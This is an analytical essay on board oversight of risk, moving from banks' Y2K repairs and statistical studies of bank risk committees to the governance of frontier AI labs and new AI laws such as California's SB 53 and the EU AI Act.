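Programmers in the 1960s and 1970s saved scarce computer memory by storing years as two digits. Such a program would read 2000 as 1900. A bank working out the length of a loan from 1998 to 2003 would get 3 − 98 = −95 years. The repair was tedious but straightforward. Organizations had to list every system that used dates, change the faulty code and test it with the clock set forward. The US Department of Commerce estimated that American businesses and governments would spend about $100 billion on the problem.

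American banks' year 2000 repairs are the clearest case of boards approving spending and overseeing it at the same time. In December 1997 federal regulators told banks to give their boards progress reports at least every quarter, so a director who voted for the repair budget could see within three months what the money had bought. Banks had to begin testing their most important internal systems by September 1998, and to finish testing and have most of the repairs in use by the end of June 1999. Examiners checked their progress.

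Other industries were less orderly. ESJ's *Countdown to Year 2000* (1998) reports that 30% of the company filings in one review never mentioned the year 2000. Only 27% of companies had finished assessing their systems, and 56% were still doing so. The article concludes that 73% had not begun to repair any code, but that figure counts the 8% that disclosed nothing about assessment as having done nothing.

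Companies were also slow to act on the year 2000 problem. Some programmers had been warning about two-digit years since the 1970s, and *Computerworld* published a widely read warning by the consultant Peter de Jager in 1993. Companies often responded 20 years or more after buying the faulty systems, though they oversaw the repairs well.

### Why boards kept up with the repairs

Everyone faced the same year 2000 deadline, and nobody could postpone it. Boards that waited learned little, and they paid more because programmers who knew old computer languages were getting scarcer. The real options argument for delay therefore hardly applied after about 1997.

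Many companies were still silent with less than two years to go, so the deadline alone was not enough. It helped that directors could understand the failure and could measure progress against it more easily than with most AI safety work. Suppose a company had 400 important systems to repair in 15 months and was finishing 20 a month. It would complete only 300, so it would need to speed up to about 27 a month. A director with no technical training could see this from one page and ask for more staff.

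Disclosure rules probably mattered less, because they came late. The SEC's *Statement of the Commission Regarding Disclosure of Year 2000 Issues and Consequences* (1998) appeared 17 months before 2000. According to Prenetta and Spiess's *SEC Issues Interpretive Release on Year 2000 Disclosure Requirements* (1998), the SEC acted because companies' disclosures had been inadequate. It asked companies to describe their readiness, costs, risks and contingency plans. In November it answered recurring questions in its *Year 2000 Disclosure Frequently Asked Questions* (1998).

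By then well-run companies were already well into the work, so the guidance can't be why they started. It may have hurried slower companies, which had to count their repaired systems before they could disclose the number. The disclosures it called for were also more useful than those under the cybersecurity rule, because investors could compare a company's progress from one quarter to the next. The cybersecurity rule has companies name the committee that oversees security, and that name may stay the same for a decade.

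In October 1998, Congress passed a law that protected companies from some lawsuits over honest statements about their year 2000 readiness. The law didn't cover SEC filings, but it let suppliers tell their customers more about which products would work. The trade associations now objecting to the cybersecurity rule want similar protection for forward-looking disclosures if the rule survives.

Boards' success with the year 2000 problem is also a weaker precedent for AI because the spending bought the repairs themselves, so a manager who spent the budget well also made the company safer. AI spending usually buys new capability, and controls may slow down the project that the manager wants to finish, a conflict boards did not have to manage in 1999.

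### Whether the repairs were worth the money

Little went wrong on January 1, 2000, and people have argued ever since about whether the work prevented a disaster or the danger was never that great. John Quiggin, an Australian economist, argued in 2005 that much of the spending had been wasteful. Countries such as Italy, Russia and South Korea had done far less than the United States or Britain and had no wave of failures. Many small businesses and schools had done almost nothing, yet they had little trouble and could repair whatever broke, often within days.

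Martyn Thomas, a British software engineer who led year 2000 work at the accounting firm Deloitte, has defended the effort by pointing to serious faults that engineers found and repaired before 2000. His firm earned money from the repairs, so he had an interest in defending them, but some faults that engineers missed did cause failures. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them were wrongly told that they had a low risk of carrying a baby with Down's syndrome.

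Quiggin's comparison between countries is good evidence against predictions of general collapse. But it understates the value of the repairs, because countries that did little still used software that suppliers had corrected for American and British customers, and some depended less on computers. Most likely, repairing the most important systems was worth the cost, and rich organisations then spent too much on the rest. Nobody can say how much they overspent, because no large bank went without the repairs to provide a comparison.

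A board could have reduced the waste by asking which systems could safely fail for a week. But the quarterly reports made it easier to ask whether the company was on schedule than whether all its repairs were necessary. Directors also had little to gain by spending less, since overspending alongside every competitor attracted no attention. Scharfstein and Stein's reasoning about failing alone applies to safety budgets as well as to investments.

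AI requires some of the same practical work as the year 2000 problem. Companies again need an inventory, much of it covering software that belongs to suppliers. Without waiting for a regulator, they can also report progress against a total, such as the share of high-risk systems that have passed a test. But AI has no single deadline, and a legislature that sets one can also move it. AI systems can also fail in more ways than mishandling a date. A program that handled the year 2000 correctly in a test would keep doing so, but a chatbot that passes its tests may behave differently next month if the supplier replaces its model. Corran's chatbot failed on questions about parcels going abroad, which its testers had never asked, so a report that 100% of systems had passed their tests would have included it.

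## Statistical studies of whether board oversight works

Delaying oversight does harm only if oversight would have changed the outcome. The year 2000 repairs offer no comparison that could show whether it would have. Economists could compare how banks fared in the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, because some had taken risk management much more seriously than others beforehand.

### Banks with strong risk managers

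Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed American bank holding companies, which together held 78% of the country's banking assets at the end of 2007. From filings for 1994 to 2009, they recorded six things about each bank every year:

- whether it had a chief risk officer, an executive in charge of risk across the whole bank;
- whether that person was an executive officer;
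- whether that person was among the five highest-paid executives;
- how the risk officer's pay compared with the chief executive's;
- whether at least one independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in banking or finance;
- whether that committee met more often than the average.

The index combines the six items using principal component analysis, a statistical method that gives most weight to items that tend to rise and fall together. The researchers therefore didn't have to choose the weights themselves. But four of the items describe an executive and two describe the board, so the index measures management's controls at least as much as board oversight.

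Ellul and Yerramilli's main measure of danger was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days in a year, which averaged 4.7% across banks. When they compared different banks, an index one standard deviation higher was associated with 5.4% lower tail risk the following year. When they compared each bank with its own past, the figure was 13.2%. These are relative reductions, so the average loss on a very bad day would fall modestly, from 4.7% to 4.4% or 4.1%.

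During the crisis, banks that had scored higher in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans and higher profits, and their tail risk was about 11% lower for each standard deviation increase in score. They also seemed to hold fewer risky mortgage securities, but this difference was no longer statistically significant once the calculation properly accounted for the size of the largest banks.

### Cautious banks or effective controls

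A cautious bank may both take fewer risks and pay its risk officer well. Its index would then predict small losses even if the risk officer achieved nothing. Causation could also run backwards, if a bad year leads a bank to cut its risks and hire a stronger risk officer at the same time.

Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for the idea that banks have lasting habits. The banks whose share prices fell most in 1998, when Russia's default shook financial markets, had weaker controls than other banks in the following decade and didn't strengthen them any faster. This counts against Cyert and March's theory that companies look for solutions after their own failures, although banks in general improved their controls after 1999.

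Comparing each bank with its own past controls for habits that stay the same, but not for a change in habits, such as when a new chief executive sells the riskiest businesses and promotes the risk officer in the same year. Ellul and Yerramilli therefore used changes at similar banks to predict changes in each bank's index. If a bank strengthens its risk management because its peers did, the change may have little to do with its own appetite for risk. Ellul and Yerramilli still found a link between strong controls and low risk, but the method fails if one event, such as a bankruptcy elsewhere, makes all the banks more cautious. They concluded only that changing appetites could not explain the whole result.

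### Banks that had to set up a committee

The Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 American financial reform law, created conditions closer to an experiment. It required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a separate board risk committee. The rules set a 2015 deadline and required the committee to have an independent chair, meet quarterly and include at least one member with experience of managing risk. Banks with at least $50 billion in assets also needed a chief risk officer.

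Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, identified 52 banks above the $10 billion line. When the law passed, 38 already had a risk committee and 14 did not comply. The researchers compared how risk changed in the two groups, a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (change at the 14 banks) − (change at the 38 banks).

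Anything that made all banks safer after 2010, such as a calmer economy, affects both groups and so cancels out in the comparison. Risk, measured by how much share prices moved from day to day, fell in both groups. It fell slightly more at the banks that already had committees, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The researchers also compared banks just above the $10 billion line with banks just below it, and again found no effect.

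Forced appointments of chief risk officers seemed to increase risk by 23% compared with the typical bank. But only four banks had to make such an appointment, and the increase was no longer significant without the crisis years of 2008 and 2009.

The researchers later extended the data to 2018. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023), they ran 120 variations of their tests. Risk was significantly lower in 3%, significantly higher in 14%, and not significantly different in 83%. At the usual significance threshold, chance alone would produce significantly lower risk in about 2.5% of tests. The 14% is harder to attribute to chance, but the tests reuse the same banks, so those roughly 17 results are not independent evidence.

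The study is good evidence against a large benefit from forcing banks to have a committee, but weaker evidence against a modest one, because 14 banks are too few to reliably reveal an improvement of the size Ellul and Yerramilli found. Risk also rose more during the crisis at the banks that already had committees, so it had further to fall afterwards, which could hide a benefit at the banks that were forced to add one.

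Lower risk may also be the wrong thing to look for. The researchers point out that a bank that understands its risks better might sensibly take more of them. A good committee should prevent losses like those at UBS, which didn't know how much risk it had taken, but the committee may still approve a risky loan that pays well.

The two studies can both be right. Ellul and Yerramilli measured how much power and experience the people in charge of risk had, while the Dodd-Frank study measured whether banks had such people. By 2008 every bank in Ellul and Yerramilli's sample had a chief risk officer, at least by their broad definition, so having one can't explain why some did better in the crisis. Balasubramanyan and colleagues describe a 2012 study by Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, in which banks' shares did better in 2007 and 2008 if the chief risk officer reported to the board, while having a risk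 committee made no difference. A law can create a committee much more easily than it can make anyone listen to it, as Krawiec's argument about cosmetic compliance would suggest.

Oversight might even encourage risk. The sociologists Pernell, Jung and Dobbin found that banks that hired chief risk officers between 1995 and 2010 then took more risk with derivatives. They attributed this to "moral licensing", in which people behave less carefully because they feel they have already done the responsible thing. A manager who knows that an AI committee exists might likewise test a chatbot less thoroughly.

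### Technology committees and reported breaches

Outside banking, Higgs, Pinsker, Smith and Young (2016) found that companies with a board technology committee were more likely to report a computer security breach in a given year than companies without one. Newer committees accounted for most of the difference, which shrank as committees became established. Share prices fell less after an external attack if the company had a committee, which suggests that investors valued these committees.

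Companies that hold a lot of customer data attract hackers and also have more reason to set up a technology committee. Some boards create a committee because of an attack, just as Boeing's board created its safety committee after two crashes. A correlation between technology committees and breaches therefore doesn't show that the committees cause breaches.

A new committee can also increase the number of breaches a company reports while reducing the number it suffers. Suppose 100 companies without committees suffer 10 breaches a year in total, and notice and report half of them. The companies then set up committees, which cut breaches to 8 a year and improve monitoring, so the companies report 80% of them. Reported breaches rise from 5 to 6.4 a year.

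AI makes this problem worse, because many AI failures are harder to notice than data theft. Corran recorded no chatbot errors until its engineers built a log. A study of recorded errors would have found that the chatbot got much worse just as the board began to oversee it.

### AI expertise and company results

Research on directors' knowledge of AI has mostly looked at profits. MIT's Center for Information Systems Research reported in 2025 that companies whose boards understood digital technology and AI outperformed their peers by 10.9 percentage points in return on equity, which is profit divided by the shareholders' stake in the company.

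Ten or so part-time directors are unlikely to have caused much of such a huge difference. Profitable technology companies can easily recruit directors who know about AI, and borrowing more can raise a company's return on equity without any change in how well it operates. The figure also doesn't measure whether these boards prevented discriminatory hiring or misleading chatbots. A company could have excellent returns even if its directors knew AI well but cared only about growth and oversaw its use very poorly.

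Researchers who rely on filings also struggle to tell when a board acquired its expertise. Many companies have added AI experience to the biography of a director they already had, and that director then appears in the data as a new AI expert in the year the biography changed. If the company's profits rise that year, researchers using a regression (a calculation of how one quantity varies with others) may attribute the rise to new expertise, even though the company only changed how it described the director.

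### Boards that discuss AI at every meeting

Protiviti said that boards with AI as a standing agenda item are "significantly more likely to achieve strong returns on investment". Among organisations reporting high returns on AI, 63% had boards that discussed it at every meeting, compared with 13% of those reporting low returns.

Those percentages show how often successful companies discuss AI. They don't show how often companies that discuss AI succeed, which is what a director would want to know. And a gap this large can appear even if discussion achieves nothing. Take 1,000 invented companies, and suppose that within each column of this table, boards that discuss AI at every meeting do no better than the rest:

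| | AI is central to the business | AI is a minor tool |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 200 | 800 |
| Discuss AI at every board meeting | 80% | 10% |
| Get high returns on AI | 75% | 5% |

The example has 190 companies with high returns, 150 from the first column and 40 from the second. Of these, 124 (80% of 150 plus 10% of 40), or 65%, discuss AI at every meeting. Of the 810 companies with low returns, 116, or 14%, do. This almost reproduces Protiviti's result, and the only cause of the difference in the example is that some companies have more use for AI than others.

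Self-rating probably widens the gap further, since the same person described both the board's meetings and the returns. Respondents who reported high returns were positive about nearly everything. Of these, 95% were confident that their organisation could integrate AI into its operations, compared with 33% of those reporting low returns, and 93% were confident in its strategy for responsible AI, compared with 42%. Some of them must work at excellent companies, but others may just be enthusiastic.

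### Boards with enforced AI policies

OnBoard, which sells software for running board meetings, makes a similar claim. Its *2026 Board Effectiveness Survey* reports that boards with an enforced AI policy "rate themselves 32 points more effective" than boards with none. Of the 531 people involved in governance whom the company surveyed, only 32 reported an enforced policy, meaning one with signatures and regular reviews, while 202 had no policy. The policies cover directors' own use of AI for board work, so the claim has little to do with overseeing the company's AI.

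Luck is unlikely to explain the gap between 88% and 55%, since the margin of error with samples of 32 and 202 is about 13 points either way. The larger problem is that OnBoard asked whether the board's success had improved or declined compared with 12 months earlier. An excellent board that stayed excellent would count as less effective than a very bad board that improved slightly. *Board Effectiveness in the AI Era* (Blanc, 2026) repeats the 32-point figure on OnBoard's website without mentioning this.

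The question also builds in a link between policies and progress, because someone whose board has just adopted an AI policy has an obvious example of improvement in mind, especially if they helped to write it. OnBoard acknowledges that boards with enforced policies are more likely to be corporate, larger or better resourced. Of these boards, 78% also expressed strong interest in buying a secure AI product, compared with 20% of boards without a policy. The survey may have found well-funded boards that like new technology and think things are going well.

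### What a convincing study would need

A study of AI oversight could avoid most of these problems if a rule required some boards to act but not similar ones. The EU's NIS2 directive may already have created this situation by accident, because most member countries missed its deadline. Researchers could compare companies whose directors had to start overseeing security early with similar companies in countries that acted later. They would have to check that governments didn't act early because their companies were already better prepared. To test whether AI oversight works, a legislature could phase in a similar duty, perhaps by drawing lots to decide which companies go first.

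Such a study would need many companies, because serious failures are rare. Suppose again that good oversight cuts the yearly chance of a serious AI failure from 3% to 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this in one year, with the usual threshold for statistical significance, each group would need about

7.84 × (0.03 × 0.97 + 0.01 × 0.99) / (0.03 − 0.01)² ≈ 764 companies.

That is three times the 245 American companies that ISS found disclosing board oversight of AI. With 14 companies, as in the Dodd-Frank study, researchers would expect one serious failure every two and a half years without good oversight and one every seven years with it. The bank studies could use small samples because share prices move every day, but a biased hiring tool would barely move a large company's share price.

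Researchers could study fewer companies if they measured common errors instead of rare disasters. They should also collect the data themselves, because a company with better monitoring would report more errors and look worse. For example, they could put the same 500 questions to every company's chatbot, or send matched job applications through its hiring tool, before and after the rule takes effect. They would also need to see board papers, or at least interview directors, to tell a committee that challenges managers from one that only meets the legal minimum. Otherwise, if a study found no effect, researchers couldn't tell whether oversight doesn't work or the rule failed to produce any.

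## Who oversees safety at frontier AI companies

Weak oversight of AI could do the most harm at the frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models. There are too few labs for a statistical study, but they have published a good deal about who has the authority to make which decisions. AI is one risk among many for an ordinary company such as Corran, but it is a lab's product, so overseeing the risk at a lab can mean telling the company not to train or sell its next model.

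The labs' published safety policies mostly leave that decision to executives, and directors come into it only if they choose to overrule them.

| Company | Who normally decides on a release | Who could overrule them | Who chooses the directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Senior executives | The board | An outside trust chooses four of seven, and the founders' votes decide the rest |
| OpenAI | The chief executive or a delegate | The Safety and Security Committee | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit |
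| Alphabet | Internal review groups | The board | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who hold more than half of the votes |
| Meta | Senior research and product managers | The board | Mark Zuckerberg, who holds 60.6% of the votes |
| xAI (part of SpaceX) | Executives | SpaceX's board | Elon Musk, who holds most of the votes |

Directors almost certainly have to vote before a lab can sign a $100 billion contract for computing power, but the lab will release a new model unless somebody stops it.

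### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had to explain its governance to investors before it listed on Nasdaq in November 2026. It did so mainly in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), where it calls its structure "novel". The company raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

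At Anthropic, a Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and removes most of the directors. Its five seats are for outsiders with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explained that the number of directors the trust could elect would grow as the company got older and raised more money. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the number is now four out of seven.

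Anthropic's seven founders control the election of the other three directors through a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters and no right to profits. Lichtenberg (2026) explains how the share works in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. A founder who gives away 98% of their ordinary shares still has a say in how the Class F share votes. If most of the founders can't agree, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Anthropic warns public shareholders that, unless the founders are deadlocked, they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

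The trust can choose and replace directors, but its shares give it no veto over products. To stop a model that the chief executive wants to release, the trustees would have to persuade the directors they chose or replace them with others who would act in time. That could work against a chief executive who had been reckless for a year, but it is a slow way to stop a launch that is days away.

Four trustees were in place in October 2026:

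- Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust and runs a global health charity;
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank;
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve;
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security.

None of the trustees made a career in AI safety research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. This may matter less than it seems, because the trustees mainly choose directors, and people with long experience of institutions may be good at that. Their choices include Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. According to Anthropic, he has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, so he knows what it is like to need a regulator's permission before selling a product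 that could harm people. But he may still need help to challenge a test of an AI model.

Mowshowitz also points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Anthropic's employees get a class of shares that vote only on certain matters, presumably including this one. Before the listing, a supermajority of investors could end the arrangement, according to a paper described by Fortune (2026). *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises the concern that anyone who read the full trust agreement might conclude the trust had no real power.

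The power to override the trust now seems to rest more with Anthropic's founders and employees. They may care more about the company's mission than outside investors do, but most also own shares that could lose value if it held back a model.

### What the board itself must decide

Kevin Frazier, who studies AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit requirement for Anthropic to leave release decisions to its board. Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer decided whether a model was safe enough to keep training or to release. Before going ahead, they had to send their decision and the evidence to the board and the trust, so the directors would have time to object, but the executives didn't need their consent. Anthropic has revised the policy several times since.

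Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules because its founders hold more than half of the votes. Such companies don't need a majority-independent board or independent committees for pay and nominations, but they still need an independent audit committee. Nasdaq doesn't require any company to have a safety committee.

Two of Anthropic's seven directors also run the company. Dario Amodei is chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei is president and chair of the board. A chair usually has a lot of influence over what directors discuss and for how long, so outside directors who doubted a model's safety might have to raise their concerns with an executive first.

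### How much Anthropic has promised to spend

Anthropic has promised to spend about $900 billion, mostly on computing. Several other totals have been reported, and the lowest is less than half that.

| Total | Reported in 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $518 billion | September 29 | Compute costs in early reports on the prospectus |
| $417 billion | October 26 | Future leases and similar deals |
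| $542–567 billion | October 26 | The $417 billion plus an estimate for later years |
| About $800 billion | October 28 | Mowshowitz's estimate |
| $895.4 billion | November 2 | All purchase commitments and leases signed as of and after September 30 |
| $900.9 billion | November 10 | The same, updated |

The $518 billion figure comes from *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026), written before Anthropic published its registration statement. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reported the $417 billion figure. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) added $125 billion to $150 billion of computing that Anthropic expected to need between 2028 and 2031.

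Forlini also says that Anthropic signed the $417 billion of deals on December 31, 2025, which can't be right. According to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026), on that date Anthropic had $54.6 billion of purchase commitments and about $50.2 billion of leases that had not yet started, or $104.8 billion at most. Six months later, the purchase commitments were $265.6 billion and the leases were $321.4 billion, and Anthropic then signed or amended agreements worth about $245 billion more. The three later amounts add up to $832 billion, close to Mowshowitz's estimate, but Global Data Center Hub warns that some of the filing's measures overlap.

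Anthropic left its own total blank in October and filled it in a week later, so the later figures are the best ones. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Nearly all of the remaining $449.3 billion falls due between 2031 and 2045.

Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, about 0.15% of the value of the leases it had signed but not yet started. A board that controlled only capital spending would have missed almost all of the combined amount.

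### What the commitments do to a decision to wait

*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Four quarters at that level would bring in about $68 billion, slightly less than the $70.7 billion due for computing and other commitments over the following year. Some of the contracts require payment even for capacity Anthropic doesn't use, so if directors held back a model for six months, the company would still owe rent on the machines meant to run it.

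Anthropic's suppliers also have some influence. Rijo (2026) found in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. A director who votes to delay a release might therefore put some of that money at risk.

Anthropic can afford to wait. It had $131 billion on hand before the listing, by Mowshowitz's count. Dario Amodei has said that the company plans its computing around a pessimistic forecast, near the tenth percentile of possible growth, so that it could still pay its bills if demand disappointed. A board could use the same margin to pay for a delay. But every large new computing contract uses up some of that margin, so a board that approves one also leaves the company less able to afford caution later.

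The November 2 amendment included a new safety warning as well as the $895.4 billion total. Just as it was taking on most of these obligations, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" one of the danger thresholds in its own safety policy, the one for AI that dramatically speeds up progress. Investors could see how much the company owed, but Frazier still couldn't find a rule saying who would make the final decision about a dangerous model.

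### OpenAI's committee with a veto

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety measures and halt the release of a model, even one that meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. It has these powers under a memorandum that OpenAI signed with California's attorney general in October 2025. The committee is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns 26% of OpenAI Group, the business that makes ChatGPT, but appoints and removes all of the business's directors.

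The memorandum exists because OpenAI began as a charity. The attorneys general of California, where it operates, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, supervise charities and spent about a year reviewing its plan to turn the business into a public benefit corporation. Under the terms they secured, OpenAI Group's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety and security questions, whereas Anthropic's directors must balance the two.

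The committee doesn't have to approve each release. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses each model's risks and recommends safeguards. Chief executive Sam Altman or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. So the veto is only useful if the committee hears about a problem early enough, understands it and is willing to stop a product that the chief executive has approved.

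It is less clear whether the committee could stop a training run. The memorandum mentions releases, while the OpenAI Foundation describes the committee's role more broadly, as governance over safety and security practices "across all of OpenAI", which could include training and the company's internal use of a model. The difference matters because a lab can face serious risks before any release, for example if someone steals the model.

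### Paul Christiano's two jobs

Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business, and Bret Taylor chairs both boards. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law specialist, told Stokel-Walker that in this position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." She still thought the 2025 settlement was much better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants.

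Two people on the safety committee, however, have no vote on the business's board. Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, is a director only of the Foundation. Paul Christiano, whom the Foundation appointed in September 2026, can only observe the business board's meetings. Christiano knows more about the risk he oversees than most company directors know about theirs. From 2017 to 2021 he led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and he then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit.

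Christiano is also a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests frontier models. The Foundation says he will recuse himself in that role from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. These recusals limit his government work but don't stop him from voting on OpenAI's safety as a committee member.

They deal with the most obvious conflict of interest, since nobody should test OpenAI's models for the government while helping to govern the company. But they also deprive the government of one of its best-qualified people for evaluating every other lab's models. And they don't cover general policy, such as how the government should test models, even though that policy affects OpenAI as much as anyone.

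The settlement may not last. A critic told Fortune in June 2026 that they would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify it if the structure made it hard to go public at a good price. While it lasts, outsiders would struggle to tell whether the committee was using its powers because, as Aprill points out, OpenAI doesn't have to publish much about how it is governed.

### Alphabet, Meta and xAI

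Alphabet owns Google DeepMind outright, so the directors who oversee DeepMind's safety on behalf of shareholders also oversee Alphabet's advertising, phone and cloud computing businesses. In the 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, DeepMind says a model that reaches one of its danger thresholds needs approval from an appropriate corporate governance body before general release, but doesn't say that this body is Alphabet's board.

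Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 is more explicit about training. If a model reaches the highest risk level and Meta can't reduce the risk, the company promises to stop developing it. Under the framework, research and product leaders assess the risk. Meta's board has a committee for AI, but Zuckerberg has enough votes to choose the board's members.

Some shareholders are now suing over how long that control will last. *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan* (Dina, 2026) describes the suit, filed in the Delaware Court of Chancery on October 27, 2026. Under the plan, every shareholder will receive one new non-voting share for each share they own. Zuckerberg could then sell his new shares, for example to pay a proposed California wealth tax, and keep all his votes. Two union funds and two individual investors want the court to stop the plan before the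 new shares start trading on January 19, 2027.

According to the complaint, Zuckerberg first asked for a pay package and 20 new shares for each existing one. A special committee of three directors called this "excessive". The shareholders say he "bullied" the committee by threatening to leave California and to block Meta from issuing new voting shares to fund its plans. They also say the directors were not independent of him. This matters because a 2025 Delaware law can protect a deal between a company and its controlling shareholder if a committee of independent directors approves it.

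Meta's need for money doesn't by itself threaten Zuckerberg's voting majority. If his 60.6% of the votes comes almost entirely from ten-vote shares, Meta has about 5.5 billion votes. To bring him down to 50%, it would have to issue about 1.2 billion new one-vote shares, nearly half as many shares as it has now. The $95 billion stock sale that Meta announced in October would require that many only if the shares sold for about $80 each, far below the market price. Zuckerberg would put his control at greater risk by selling his own ten-vote shares, which become one-vote shares when sold.

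The suit isn't about AI safety, but if Zuckerberg wins, he can turn part of his stake into cash and still choose the directors who oversee AI. If the complaint is accurate, three outside directors faced a controlling shareholder who could withhold the money for the company's plans. Directors who wanted to stop one of the company's AI models would be in much the same position.

Musk founded xAI as a public benefit corporation in Nevada, but the company dropped that status in 2024. SpaceX, his rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026 and listed its own shares in June. xAI's risk management framework of August 2025 makes employees called risk owners responsible for particular dangers and gives no board committee a veto. SpaceX is a Texas company, so Delaware's rules on oversight don't govern its directors. In Texas, a listed company can set a minimum stake for shareholders who want to bring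 a derivative suit, as high as 3% of its shares, or $30 billion of stock at a company worth $1 trillion.

### Who can sue a public benefit corporation

OpenAI Group and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance the interests of shareholders, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the company's stated public purpose. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The company added a Long-Term Benefit Trust to the basic public benefit corporation structure (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023).

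The public benefit corporation form allows directors to be cautious. If Anthropic's board delayed a profitable model because it might help someone build a weapon, shareholders could hardly object that the directors had considered the public. Alphabet's directors could probably do the same, because the business judgment rule would protect a delay that they honestly thought was good for the company in the long run. The legal form matters most when caution would not benefit the company financially, even in the long run.

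The duty to balance does much less to force directors to be careful. The law presumes they have met it if their decision was informed and disinterested and a sensible person could have approved it. Only shareholders can sue to enforce it, so outsiders can't, even if the company's models injure them. At a private company, the shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares. At a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough.

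Anthropic's listing therefore greatly reduced the number of shares needed to bring this suit. Lichtenberg reports that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company, so 2% is about 340 million shares, which would be worth about $25 billion at $74, the middle of the price range Anthropic set in November. A group of shareholders can now sue with about 27,000 shares. OpenAI Group is still private, so only its largest investors can sue over its balance, and they mostly want a return on their money.

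These limits apply only to suits about the balance. Delaware sets no such minimum for an ordinary Caremark claim. The attorneys general can also act if the OpenAI Foundation's directors neglect its charitable mission.

People who don't own shares must rely on other kinds of law. In November 2026, several California nonprofits asked a court to bar five groups of AI developers from developing or deploying more capable systems, EconoTimes reported. The suit is against the companies, so it would not make any director personally liable even if it succeeded.

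### What new AI laws require of leaders

Most rules for frontier AI apply to the company and let it decide what its board should do. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, goes a little further. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how internal governance will make sure people follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

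The whistleblower rules matter most for boards. A large developer must give employees an anonymous channel for reporting catastrophic dangers and breaches of the law. At least once a quarter, it must share those reports and its responses with its officers and directors, but a report that accuses one of them of wrongdoing doesn't go to that person. Boeing's board lacked something close to this before the 737 MAX crashes, a regular way for bad news to reach directors even if the chief executive didn't want it to. The arrangement depends on employees knowing about a problem and trusting the channel.

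New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows California's law closely. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new state office will oversee them. The act leaves each company to decide what role its board plays.

The European Union has written the most about boards. Its AI Act imposes binding duties on the developers of the most capable models, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. Companies can show compliance by following the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Those that sign the code's safety chapter agree to assign responsibility for overseeing the most serious risks, for example to the board's risk or audit committee or another suitable independent body. They also agree to give the people who manage those risks enough staff, money, computing power and access to information. OpenAI,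 Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign any of it.

### When breaking a promise becomes breaking the law

Laws like SB 53 may expose directors to Caremark claims that would otherwise fail. No court has accepted this argument, which is an inference from the new statutes and the older cases.

SolarWinds' directors escaped liability partly because their company had broken no law. Until recently, AI labs' safety frameworks were voluntary commitments. If a lab promised to test every model for its ability to help make biological weapons, then skipped the tests to meet a launch date, it might have misled investors or customers, but skipping the tests was not itself illegal.

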